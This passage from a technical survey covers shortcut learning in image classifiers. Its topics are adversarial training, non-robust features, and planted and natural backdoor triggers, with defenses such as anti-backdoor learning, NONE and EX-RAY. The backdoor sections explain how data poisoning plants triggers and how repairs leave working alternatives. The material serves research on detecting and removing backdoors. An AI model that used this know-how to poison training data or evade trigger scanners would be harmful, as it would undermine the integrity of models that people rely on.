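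Gains on ImageNet without planted shortcuts were much smaller. The table shows the accuracy of a simple classifier after training on four pretext tasks. It also includes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a form of adversarial training that takes little compute. FGSM moves every pixel one step in the direction that raises the loss.

| Pretext task | No adversary | FGSM | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
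| Name the rotation | 46.6% | 48.1% | 48.6% |
| Match altered copies of a picture | 43.7% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Locate one patch relative to another | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| Put shuffled patches in order | 37.2% | 39.3% | 40.9% |

On a collection of scenes the networks had not trained on, the lens still added 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points, while the effect of FGSM ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.7.

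The gains were modest partly because the networks without an adversary already had some protection. Researchers had spent years finding shortcuts in these tasks by hand and designing edits against them, such as turning some pictures grey at random. The lens could make up for leaving out the grey pictures, but not for leaving out another edit, which standardises the colours of each patch separately. This is probably because removing the colour cue, though it is easy to learn, means shifting the colour of a whole patch, which incurs a large penalty when every pixel counts.

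With SimCLR, a stronger method that already blurs its training pictures and distorts their colours, the lens lowered ImageNet accuracy at every strength tested. But it raised the share of cue-conflict images that the network classified by shape from 29% to over 40%, and the average score on 19 other tasks from 48.8 to 51.5. Most of the gain in average score came from tasks with specialised images and tasks about the structure of a scene. The score on ordinary photographs fell slightly.

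### When the easy cue is a dog's eyes

The lens cannot distinguish a watermark from part of an animal. On the rotation task, it altered dogs' eyes and noses even when the penalty was very high, and their legs when it was lower. Eyes make it easy to tell which way up a dog is, but they are also a semantic feature that a later animal classifier may need.

Minderer and colleagues accept this and define a shortcut only by its role in the pretext task. They argue that nobody knows in advance which later task the network will serve, and that even a watermark matters to someone who wants to detect watermarks. They therefore keep both versions of each picture. On three of the four tasks, they trained the main network on altered and unaltered pictures together (the fourth task needed too much memory). The final classifier received the network's outputs for both versions, side by side. For a fair comparison,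 the classifiers without a lens received two copies of their usual output. The output for altered pictures alone also beat the baseline, by 1.1 to 3.6 points on ImageNet, so the lens improved the features themselves.

Keeping both versions makes sense when the watermark is unrelated to the later labels. If the watermark does predict them, the final classifier can learn the same shortcut from the unaltered half of the output, and nothing in its loss penalizes this.

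### Local shortcuts in labelled pictures

A supervised classifier has to deal with that case directly. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the lens for it by assuming that shortcuts are smaller than real features. They split the lens into two U-Nets. One produces a mask A, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the other produces a replacement picture R. The classifier sees

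I′ = A · R + (1 − A) · I

where I is the original. Where the mask is 1, the lens repaints the pixel completely, and where it is 0, the original remains. The penalty depends on the area of the mask and ignores how drastic the repainting is:

penalty = λ · [max(ρ, average of A) − ρ]

The lens can repaint a share ρ of the picture without penalty. On CIFAR-10 the researchers set ρ to 2.5%, or about 26 of the 1,024 pixels, and λ to 15. A mask that covers 5% of the picture therefore adds 15 × (0.05 − 0.025) = 0.375 to the loss.

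Training tended to oscillate. Once the lens had removed a shortcut, the classifier stopped using it, so the lens stopped removing it and the shortcut came back. Müller and colleagues stabilized training by also showing the classifier the unaltered images, so that it stayed responsive to the shortcut and the lens kept removing it.

The classifiers were trained on pictures with planted shortcuts and tested on pictures without them. The ImageNet task was to tell geese from pelicans in grey pictures, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

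| Pictures | Planted shortcut | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dot whose position gives the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans | None | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Geese and pelicans | Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans | Watermark across the picture | 52.4% | 61.0% |

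The lens recoloured dots whose colour indicated the class and painted over dots whose position did. It did worst with the watermark, which stretches across the whole picture. The method doesn't handle shortcuts such as backgrounds, which the researchers leave to future work. Tests on clean pictures also don't show what a classifier does when a dot indicates one class and the rest of the picture another. A classifier that kept seeing unaltered pictures in training might still follow the dot.

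The free area has to match the size of the shortcut. On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked when ρ was about the size of the dot, and a much larger value let the lens damage the object. Choosing it therefore requires some knowledge of the shortcut, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The method could also fail when the semantic feature is small, since a small tumour on a scan would fit inside the free area as easily as a hospital's marker does.

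Müller and colleagues also trained on chest X-rays labelled as healthy, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. The lens removed text and markers. Attribution maps, which score each part of an image by its estimated influence on the decision, shifted from the corners towards the lungs. The researchers had no X-rays without shortcuts to test on, so they could not show that the diagnoses improved.

### Changing the network's description of the picture

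An adversary can also work without changing the pixels. In *contrastive learning*, an encoder turns each picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and is trained to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. If colour is enough to match the copies, the encoder may learn little else. According to MIT News' *Avoiding shortcut solutions in artificial intelligence*, researchers first tried making the pairs harder to tell apart. The encoder got better at capturing some features but worse at others, and seemed to lose the simpler ones.

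Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, therefore proposed *implicit feature modification*. Let s⁺ be the similarity between the vectors of two copies, and sᵢ⁻ the similarity between one copy and another picture i. The usual loss is

−log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ e^(sᵢ⁻/τ)) ]

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The adversary can move the vectors by a distance ε. Its most damaging move turns s⁺ into s⁺ − ε and each sᵢ⁻ into sᵢ⁻ + ε, so it needs no search. Take s⁺ = 0.9, a single other picture with a similarity of 0.3, and τ = 0.5. The loss is 0.26, and with ε = 0.1 it rises to 0.37.

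The encoder trains on both losses together, so it has to solve the task both with the features it already uses and with those features weakened. This is meant to stop it from exchanging one feature for another. The method probably also counteracts gradient starvation, because the shifted loss takes longer to shrink.

Robinson and colleagues tested this method on artificial pictures that vary in shape, colour and texture. At each of three temperatures, a simple classifier could read all three properties from the encoder's output more accurately than without the method. Changing only the temperature or choosing harder comparison pictures made some properties easier to read at the expense of others.

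Later results were mixed. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) planted a marker unique to each pair of picture and caption, so that a network could match the two without using their content. When the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs, implicit feature modification reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Even with this method, VSE++, a smaller model trained from scratch, almost never found the right match without the markers. This may be because a perfect marker can make matching vectors almost identical and others very different, so that a small shift barely raises the loss.

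### Adversarial training as feature suppression

Adversarial training applies the min-max formula directly to the pixels. For each picture, it searches for the change that raises the loss most within a fixed distance of the original, then trains the classifier on the altered picture. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, takes several small steps that each raise the loss, and moves the picture back within the permitted distance whenever a step takes it beyond.

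Researchers developed the method for security, to resist adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that still make a network choose the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) connected the method to the question of which features a classifier learns.

They consider two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and treat a feature f as any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is *useful* if, for some ρ > 0,

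E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is *robustly useful* if, for some γ > 0, this still holds after the adversary has made the worst permitted change:

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A *non-robust feature* is useful but stops being so under attack.

In an invented example, a classifier can use two cues. A measurement of the outline averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1 within each class. A faint pixel pattern averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. Each cue alone identifies the class 84% of the time, and after scaling each has a usefulness of 0.71. If an adversary can change either measurement by up to 0.3, the outline's usefulness falls to about 0.5, while the pattern's falls to −1.41, which means the pattern now points to the wrong class.

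Standard training has no reason to prefer the outline. Ilyas and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does when both classes follow bell curves, in a slightly relaxed version of the problem. The classifier learns the correct class means, but it treats a cue with variance σ² as if its variance were

σ²/2 + c + √(cσ² + σ⁴/4)

where c is 0 without an adversary and grows with the permitted distance. With c = 0.1, the outline's variance rises from 1 to 1.19 and the pattern's from 0.01 to 0.137. A cue's average contribution to the score is its squared mean divided by this variance. Under standard training both cues contribute 1. Under adversarial training the outline contributes 0.84 and the pattern 0.07. The classifier has almost stopped using the pattern, although the pattern is as predictive as before.

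Real pictures don't come with a list of features, so the researchers built datasets to separate the two kinds. For the first, they trained a network adversarially. Then, for every training picture x, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to x. The new picture kept the label of x. In principle, only features that the adversarially trained network uses can now predict the label. They called the result a robust dataset and trained an ordinary network on it with standard training. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

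| Training | Accuracy | Under attack, distance 0.25 | Under attack, distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data, with no adversary in the second round of training, produced a good part of the robustness, but considerably less than adversarial training did.

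The other construction tests whether non-robust features are enough for classification. The researchers chose a target class for each picture, changed the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, because a picture of a dog may be labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

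With random targets, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a nine-class version of ImageNet. These labels may have correlated with some visible features, because the small changes could strengthen those features slightly. To rule this out, a stricter version always used the next class as the target, so a network that relied on visible features would misclassify ordinary pictures. The network trained this way still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, so it had learned faint patterns that carry over to ordinary pictures, even though the visible features predicted its training labels just as well.

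A non-robust feature predicts the label on new pictures from the same source. It is a shortcut in this field's sense only when the classifier must also handle attacks, or pictures in which the feature's faint pattern has changed for some other reason.

### What a small budget leaves in place

Adversarial training can suppress a cue only if the permitted changes can remove or reverse it. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues allowed a distance of 0.5, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes and each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Turning one white pixel black changes three values by 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, so the adversary can't erase even a single white dot on a black background. If it spreads the allowed distance evenly over all 3,072 values in the image, it can change each by about 0.009, roughly two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

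A change of that size cannot turn grass into sand, so a background that predicts the label remains robustly useful, and the min-max loss rewards the classifier for using it. Suppressing faint but valid cues on the object could even make the problem worse, because in Alavi's model those cues help to outweigh a misleading background.

Some evidence suggests that an object's surroundings still influence adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that successful attacks on these networks altered the surroundings at least as much as the object. This shows that the networks respond to pixels outside the object, but not that they use the scenery to identify the class.

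Texture is a more likely target, since much of it consists of fine detail with low contrast. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 networks on 106 benchmarks that measure similarity to human or animal vision or performance on visual tasks. Average scores were poor predictors of resistance to attack. The average similarity to neural recordings, for example, explained at most 13% of the variation. The best predictors were benchmarks concerning texture, including several that measure how often a network classifies cue-conflict images by shape.

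Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise a network's shape bias while making it less sensitive to both shape and texture, so that correlation doesn't mean that robust networks are better at recognising shape.

### Are non-robust features real?

Ilyas and colleagues' account has drawn several objections. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help with more than one way of learning. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on them with labels, by contrastive learning, by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and by removing noise. For each method, they divided a simple classifier's accuracy on the resulting features by its accuracy after training on the original pictures.

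In the worst of the four cases, robust features kept 79% of the original accuracy and non-robust features kept 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 67% and 13%. Similarly, attacks transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks that had learned in different ways. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

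The disagreement is partly about what "real" means. Ilyas and colleagues count a pattern as real if it predicts labels on new pictures, which non-robust features do. Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether other tasks can use the information in these features, and found that they mostly can't. They took the features from networks trained on labels, so it isn't surprising that the features suit that kind of training best. Still, Li and Wang's test is probably more relevant for anyone who wants a classifier to recognise objects.

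In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of real object parts, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They trained networks on the apparently mislabelled pictures, so the networks learned mainly non-robust features. They then tested these networks on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

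On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random targets scored between 21% and 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. In the stricter version, where visible features point to the wrong class, they scored only 11% to 14%. The results were clearer on the nine-class ImageNet, with scores of 22% to 24% in the strict version, compared with 11% for guessing. So some overlap exists, but the experiment doesn't show that the shared patterns are noses or whiskers. If they are, adversarial training removes some detectors of real parts along with the artefacts.

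A third possibility is that some attacks use no feature of the data at all. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these attacks "adversarial bugs" and propose a way to identify them. They train four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and run them on the picture before and after the attack. They measure how much the copies' average prediction changes, then divide by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the attack changed something all the copies rely on, while a value near 0 means that it exploited a quirk of one network.

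For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1 depended on the size of the attack. The table shows this share for each attack size, measured as the number of brightness steps out of 255 by which the attack can change each colour value.

| Largest change per colour value | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | – |
| 3 | 40% | – |
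| 5 | 15% | 43% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 16 | – | 25% |
| 32 | – | 4% |

The smallest attacks mostly exploited quirks, while larger ones used features that the copies shared. Adversarial training made both kinds of attack harder. To manipulate shared features, an attack had to move the input about four times as far in an adversarially trained network as in a standard one. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which only smooths the loss around the learned weights, reduced the quirks but left this distance at 0.38, the same as in the standard network.

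Two checks support the distinction. First, Crawford and colleagues repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment. With ordinary attacks, accuracy was 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% when the target was the next class. With attacks designed not to affect the other copies, it fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, which is about chance. Second, after a random flip, crop, small rotation or colour change, about 86% of the pictures from the second kind of attack went back to their original class, while 95% of ordinary attacks kept working. However, the measure assumes that separately trained copies learn the same features, and the researchers expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds of attack.

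The results of Crawford and colleagues also help explain why robust datasets give less protection than adversarial training. Li, Wang and colleagues had found that networks trained on such datasets did badly under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. With changes of up to 4 brightness steps, accuracy was 3.5% after training on labels and 0.2% in the worst of the other cases. They took this to suggest that robust features alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on these networks, at 8 steps, manipulated shared features, so bugs could not account for most of the weakness. They argue that the robust dataset still contains non-robust features, because robust features are partly made of them, and that standard training learns them again.

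This fits Springer and colleagues' idea of overlap, and the three positions are more compatible than their titles suggest. Very small attacks often exploit the quirks of one network. Larger ones exploit patterns that do predict the label, and some of those patterns seem to belong to the object. The hope that one could filter the non-robust features out of a dataset once and then train normally has not held up.

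### Robustness and the pixels people use

A classifier can become more resistant to attack without using more human-like features. Linsley and colleagues measured the two separately in 283 networks. *Perturbation tolerance* is the average size of the smallest attack that changes the network's answer. *Adversarial alignment* is the rank correlation between where the attack changes the picture and where people find the evidence for its class. The human data come from ClickMe, in which people marked the parts that helped identify the object, such as animals' faces and the wheels of cars, in about 200,000 ImageNet pictures.

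More accurate networks tolerated larger attacks (a correlation of 0.70), but attacks on them matched the human maps less well (−0.53). The most accurate network, at 89.6% on ImageNet, had an alignment of −0.15, so attacks on it tended to avoid the parts of the image that people use. MixNet-L, at 79.0%, had an alignment of 0.38. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 study by the same group (Feng, Linsley and colleagues), reports the same trade-off.

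The group's remedy, the *neural harmonizer*, tells the network directly which pixels should matter. It adds a term to the usual loss:

cross-entropy + λ Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − hᵢ‖

Here g is a map of how strongly each pixel affects the network's answer, h is the human map of the same picture, and i runs over several levels of blur, so that the maps have to match in outline as well as in detail. Both maps are first put on a common scale. This method trains the network without an adversary. The human map shows which cues belong to the object, information that adversarial training lacks.

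Feng and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial training and harmonisation each improved both tolerance and alignment, but only the harmonised networks kept their accuracy on ImageNet. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 23.95, compared with 14.69 for a harmonised one, but the harmonised network was 14% more accurate. The most accurate network had no special training against attacks, yet it had about the same tolerance as the adversarially trained networks and was about 22% more accurate.

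The gain in alignment is partly a direct result of the training. The harmonizer trains the network's sensitivity map to resemble the ClickMe maps, and attacks follow that sensitivity, so the attacks should also resemble the ClickMe maps they are compared with. The gain in tolerance is more informative, because the extra term does not train for it directly. Harmonisation should also reduce reliance on a visible background more than adversarial training does, since it penalises sensitivity outside the object however large the cue is. It does not offer this protection against a misleading texture on the animal's face, because the ClickMe map marks that region as relevant.

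Adversarial training lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 90.8%, as one would expect if it removes cues that predict the label. Accuracy need not fall on every dataset. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training on this dataset produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces the perfectly accurate and robust one.

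## Trigger-like patterns and training that resists them

A *trigger* is a small or simple pattern that pushes a classifier towards one class almost regardless of the rest of the picture. A tiny but strong cue can survive adversarial training, which usually can't erase even a single white dot.

An attacker can plant a trigger by tampering with part of the training data so that a pattern appears with one label, the target class. The network learns to associate the two, and researchers call the result a backdoor or a Trojan. Natural triggers arise in networks trained normally on clean data. For both kinds, researchers report the *attack success rate*, the share of pictures carrying the pattern that the network assigns to the target class.

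*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) found that four of six types of trigger worked nearly every time on CIFAR-10, even when only 0.5% of the training pictures contained them. Gradient starvation favours frequent cues, but these rare triggers probably succeed because tampered pictures usually carry the wrong label. The object in such a picture doesn't match the label, so using it can't lower the loss, and the network has to use the trigger or memorise each picture. The trigger also looks much the same every time, so the gradients from these pictures add up.

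### One pixel against the whole object

*One-Pixel Shortcut* tests how small such a pattern can be. The researchers changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training picture, using the same position and colour for all pictures of a class. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures scored 15.6% on ordinary test pictures, compared with 94.0% after normal training. Five other architectures, including two small vision transformers, scored between 11% and 22%.

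The objects were intact, since a normally trained network labelled 99.5% of the altered pictures correctly. To check what the network trained on the altered pictures had learned, the researchers moved the pixel changes onto different pictures. This network gave the class indicated by the pixel 72.4% of the time, compared with 9.8%, or about chance, for the normally trained one. Knowing the objects beforehand didn't help much, as a ResNet-18 first trained on clean pictures also generalised badly after fine-tuning on the altered ones.

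The work belongs to research on *unlearnable examples*, pictures that their owners alter so that a network trained on them without permission learns little of use. Earlier versions spread faint noise over the whole picture, but adversarial training largely defeated them, restoring accuracy to 83.0%. When the pictures contained both the noise and the pixel, accuracy under adversarial training was 10.6%.

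### Triggers in clean data

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, describe a natural trigger in an ordinary, publicly available ImageNet classifier. When they put a particular patch of 25 by 25 pixels in the top left corner of hummingbird photographs, the network labelled 78% of them as juncos, which are small songbirds. The patch shows what looks like a junco's eye and beak, and covers just over 1% of a picture of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels.

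A network can misuse a feature that people easily recognise. This feature responds to an eye and a beak, as one would hope in a bird classifier, and someone who inspected it on its own would probably find it reassuring. But in this network, a beak in the corner of the image outweighs a whole hummingbird in the middle. The arrangement of the parts seems to matter little, as with the abstract pattern that networks label "guitar".

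Liu and colleagues consider natural triggers inevitable because these triggers come from real differences between classes. If someone replaced 80% of the hummingbird picture with a junco, the classifier's answer should change. There is no exact size at which a patch becomes fair evidence, but a patch that covers 1% of the picture and is detached from any bird is surely too small.

Natural triggers are also common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 downloaded models and found 315 of them, at least one in every model. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation pictures to a single class. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews, possibly because of the name of the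 review site Rotten Tomatoes. Tao and colleagues attribute natural triggers mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the architecture and the training procedure.

TrojAI, a large American research programme, found weaker trigger-like patterns. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran the programme to develop ways to detect planted triggers. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a search for patches that change the answers of traffic-sign classifiers, some clean and some with planted triggers. The search sometimes rediscovered a planted trigger. After the researchers excluded those cases, clean and tampered networks were about equally vulnerable. Small patches on the sign then succeeded less than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. Random noise in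 the same place almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time, so the content of the patch mattered, not just its covering part of the sign.

These results suggest that the 93.8% patch is an extreme case. They don't contradict Tao and colleagues' results, because many of the traffic-sign networks had gone through adversarial training and their task was much narrower than ImageNet.

A natural trigger can also be an object in the scene. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier that identifies facilities in aerial photographs and has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. It might then label a military base with a soccer field as a school.

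To look for such weaknesses, the TrojAI researchers compared error rates within one class. Suppose a classifier gets a share p of n pictures wrong when some attribute is present, and a share p′ of n′ pictures when it is absent. With p* as the error rate for both groups together, the score is

S = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

If a classifier gets 60 of 100 pictures wrong with the attribute and 300 of 1,000 wrong without it, S is about 6.1, far more than chance would produce. For military facilities in a large set of satellite photographs, S had an absolute value of 14.3 when pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning were compared with the rest. The researchers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, and they assumed that the time was unrelated to other attributes such as location, so this result doesn't prove that the time of day caused the errors.

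### Telling natural triggers from planted ones

Scanners for planted triggers kept raising false alarms over natural ones, so Liu and colleagues developed EX-RAY, which compares the features behind a trigger with the features that separate the two classes.

It splits the network at a late layer. Let g be the part up to that layer, which outputs a set of feature maps, and h the part after it. A mask M has a value of 1 for each map to be swapped and 0 for each map to be left alone (values in between mix the two). For hummingbirds and juncos, the method would look for the smallest mask with

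h( (1 − M) · g(hummingbird) + M · g(junco) ) = junco

and with the opposite result when the same maps move the other way. It then finds a second mask in the same manner, this time between hummingbirds without the patch and hummingbirds with it. If the two masks overlap enough, the method classifies the trigger as natural, because it works through the same features that distinguish the classes anyway. A planted trigger usually works through other features.

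In one round of the TrojAI competition, an existing scanner wrongly flagged 218 of 552 clean networks. Adding EX-RAY reduced this to 19, but it also reduced the number of tampered networks caught from 254 to 198 out of 276. In one missed case, the planted trigger was a red shape, and the two classes also differed by a red border. EX-RAY checks which features a trigger uses, and can only infer from them whether the trigger was planted.

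### Unlearning what the network learns too fast

Developers often don't know whether their training data contain a trigger. Li and colleagues designed *anti-backdoor learning* to find the affected pictures by tracking the loss during training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with nine types of planted trigger, each in 10% of the pictures. In every case the loss fell faster on those pictures than on clean ones, and for six types it was almost zero after two epochs.

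Simply removing the pictures with the lowest loss doesn't work well. A few triggered pictures keep a high loss, and 50 or 100 of them can be enough for some triggers to work. If training goes on too long, many clean pictures have a low loss too. The method therefore has two stages.

During the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces the loss ℓ of each picture with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is 0.5. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the labelled class a probability of about 61%. Above that level, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean pictures therefore hover around the threshold, while the loss on triggered pictures falls so quickly that it drops well below. At the end of this stage, the method isolates the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss. Without the threshold, the isolated set contained many more clean pictures.

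By then the network has already learned the trigger, so the remaining 80 epochs have to undo it. The method now minimises

(average loss on the other pictures) − (average loss on the isolated pictures)

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated pictures, which breaks the link between the trigger and its class.

Isolating 1% of the pictures is enough when 10% contain the trigger, in large part because the method averages the loss separately over the isolated pictures and the rest. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so the method isolates 500. If all of them contain the trigger, another 4,500 remain among the other 49,500 pictures and still train the network to use it. But those 4,500 make up only 9% of their average, while the isolated ones make up all of theirs, so unlearning has about 11 times as much weight as relearning. When half of all pictures contain the trigger,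 the ratio falls to about 2, and at 70% to about 1.4. This calculation is rough because each picture's effect on the network also depends on its current loss, but the results do weaken as the share of pictures with the trigger rises. The table shows attack success rates after anti-backdoor learning. Without a defence, these triggers worked every time at the two lower shares.

| Type of trigger | In 10% of pictures | In 50% | In 70% |
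|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed patch (BadNets) | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Patch fitted to a network (Trojan) | 4% | 16% | 29% |
| Faint image over the whole picture (Blend) | 16% | 27% | 62% |
| Pattern that varies by picture (Dynamic) | 18% | 26% | 69% |

Across ten types of trigger on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. On data with no planted trigger, the method lowered accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.4%.

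The method depends on the trigger being easy to learn. Wang, Zhai and colleagues tested it in *Training with More Confidence* (2022) on triggers whose target class depends on the object in the picture. The network has to recognise the object before it can use such a trigger, so it learns the trigger more slowly. On traffic signs, the trigger still worked 93.9% of the time after anti-backdoor learning. The method also often failed with two older types of network, even when the trigger was a simple patch, possibly because those networks learned the triggers more slowly.

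The same dependence would probably make it work poorly against ordinary shortcuts. In clean data, the pictures a network learns fastest may be typical cows on typical grass. Raising the loss on those pictures would make the network rely less on both the cow and the grass.

### Resetting near-linear units

Wang and colleagues proposed a different defence, NONE (short for "non-linearity"), which looks for signs of a trigger inside the network. It is based on the geometry of triggered pictures. If pictures have only three pixels, with brightness values x, y and z, a trigger that sets z to 0.9 puts every picture on the plane z = 0.9. A network with this trigger must give the target class everywhere on that plane. Wang and colleagues prove a general version for triggers that overwrite fixed pixels, assuming that the trigger always works and that the network has no others.

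Ordinary classes rarely fill such flat regions, so the researchers looked for what produces them. A ReLU unit acts as a linear unit when its inputs are nearly always positive, because it passes positive inputs through unchanged. In a network where the researchers knew which units carried the trigger, those units had mostly positive inputs when the trigger was present, but not otherwise.

NONE repeats four steps during training:

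1. Train the network as usual, then record every unit's value on every training picture.
2. Flag the units that are almost always on the positive side, with a threshold of 95%.
3. For each flagged unit, separate a main group of values from the outlying ones. Remove the pictures whose outlying values are many standard deviations from the main group's average.
4. Give the flagged units new random weights and continue training.

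Without the third step, a reset unit could learn the trigger again from the same pictures. In tests on CIFAR-10, this step found at least 98% of the pictures that contained the trigger, and at least 98% of the pictures it removed did contain the trigger.

Across 28 combinations of planted trigger, dataset and network, NONE reduced the triggers' average success rate from 93.3% to 1.9%, while anti-backdoor learning reduced it only to 68.6%. For standard planted triggers, Wang and colleagues report a success rate 54.83 times lower with NONE than without a defence.

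For natural triggers, the success rate fell by a factor of only 1.75, from an average of 71% to 41% across four networks, with patches that covered between 2% and 12% of the picture. The defence therefore weakened these triggers without removing them, but it still did better than the other defence tested, which sometimes made them stronger.

EX-RAY's findings suggest why the gain is so much smaller. With a natural trigger, there are no tampered pictures to remove. If the trigger uses features that separate the classes, a network that loses them is likely to learn them again from the same data. A small repair experiment by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They fine-tuned five clean and five tampered CIFAR-10 networks to ignore the triggers that a scanner had found, then measured how large a new trigger had to be. The required size grew about fivefold in the tampered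 networks but only 2.3-fold in the clean ones. The clean networks also lost more accuracy, 2.8 points compared with 1.0 for the tampered ones.

NONE is also less effective against large planted triggers. On CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, a 3 by 3 pixel patch worked 1% of the time after the defence, a 15 by 15 patch worked 32% of the time, and a 20 by 20 patch almost always worked. On clean data, the method lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and by four to five points on a ten-class version of ImageNet.

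### Removing a trigger and leaving others

The theorem behind NONE assumes a network with exactly one trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that planting one trigger usually makes others work too. A network turns many different pictures into similar internal features, so several patterns can produce the same shift as the original trigger.

They measured this shift as the difference between the network's average features with and without the trigger:

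d = (μ_trigger − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trigger − μ_clean‖

where each μ is a long list of feature values and the denominator scales the result to length 1. To check that d captured the effect of the trigger, they took the features of clean pictures and moved them gradually along it. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% after 60% of the full shift, and to nearly 100% after all of it.

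The researchers then applied two published repair methods to networks with planted triggers. Afterwards the original trigger worked between 7% and 21% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. But Abad and colleagues could still produce the target class 63% to 87% of the time by searching for other small changes that moved the features along d. A developer who tested only the original trigger would therefore wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. Fine-tuning a network to ignore one of these other changes didn't reliably help, since the search could find new ones.

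The search fits each alternative to a single picture, so the alternatives are not quite triggers in the same sense. They also change each colour value by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, and changes that large can often push even an untampered network to a chosen class. Before any repair, a standard adversarial attack that didn't use d succeeded about as often on CIFAR-10. The success rates alone therefore don't prove that the original weakness survived. It is better evidence that the changes follow the direction of the planted trigger, and a single alternative pattern that worked on many pictures would be even stronger evidence.

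Reese and colleagues similarly conclude from the TrojAI programme that repairs can weaken a planted trigger, but that nobody can yet be certain of removing it completely without harming the network's normal performance. Tao and colleagues are more optimistic about natural triggers. They found that retraining a model against the kinds they had identified could remove them while lowering accuracy by less than two points. That result covers only the kinds of trigger they knew how to search for, so a repaired network still needs a new search as well as a test with the old patterns.

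## Reweighting examples and repairing a trained network

Anti-backdoor learning isolates the few pictures that contain a trigger and trains the network to misclassify them. An ordinary shortcut calls for nearly the opposite approach, because most training pictures fit the shortcut and the useful ones are the few exceptions, such as a duck in a forest. Developers can give these exceptions more weight during training, or use them to repair a network that has already learned the shortcut.

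### The four groups in Waterbirds

Researchers have tested many of these methods on Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Its 4,795 training pictures fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
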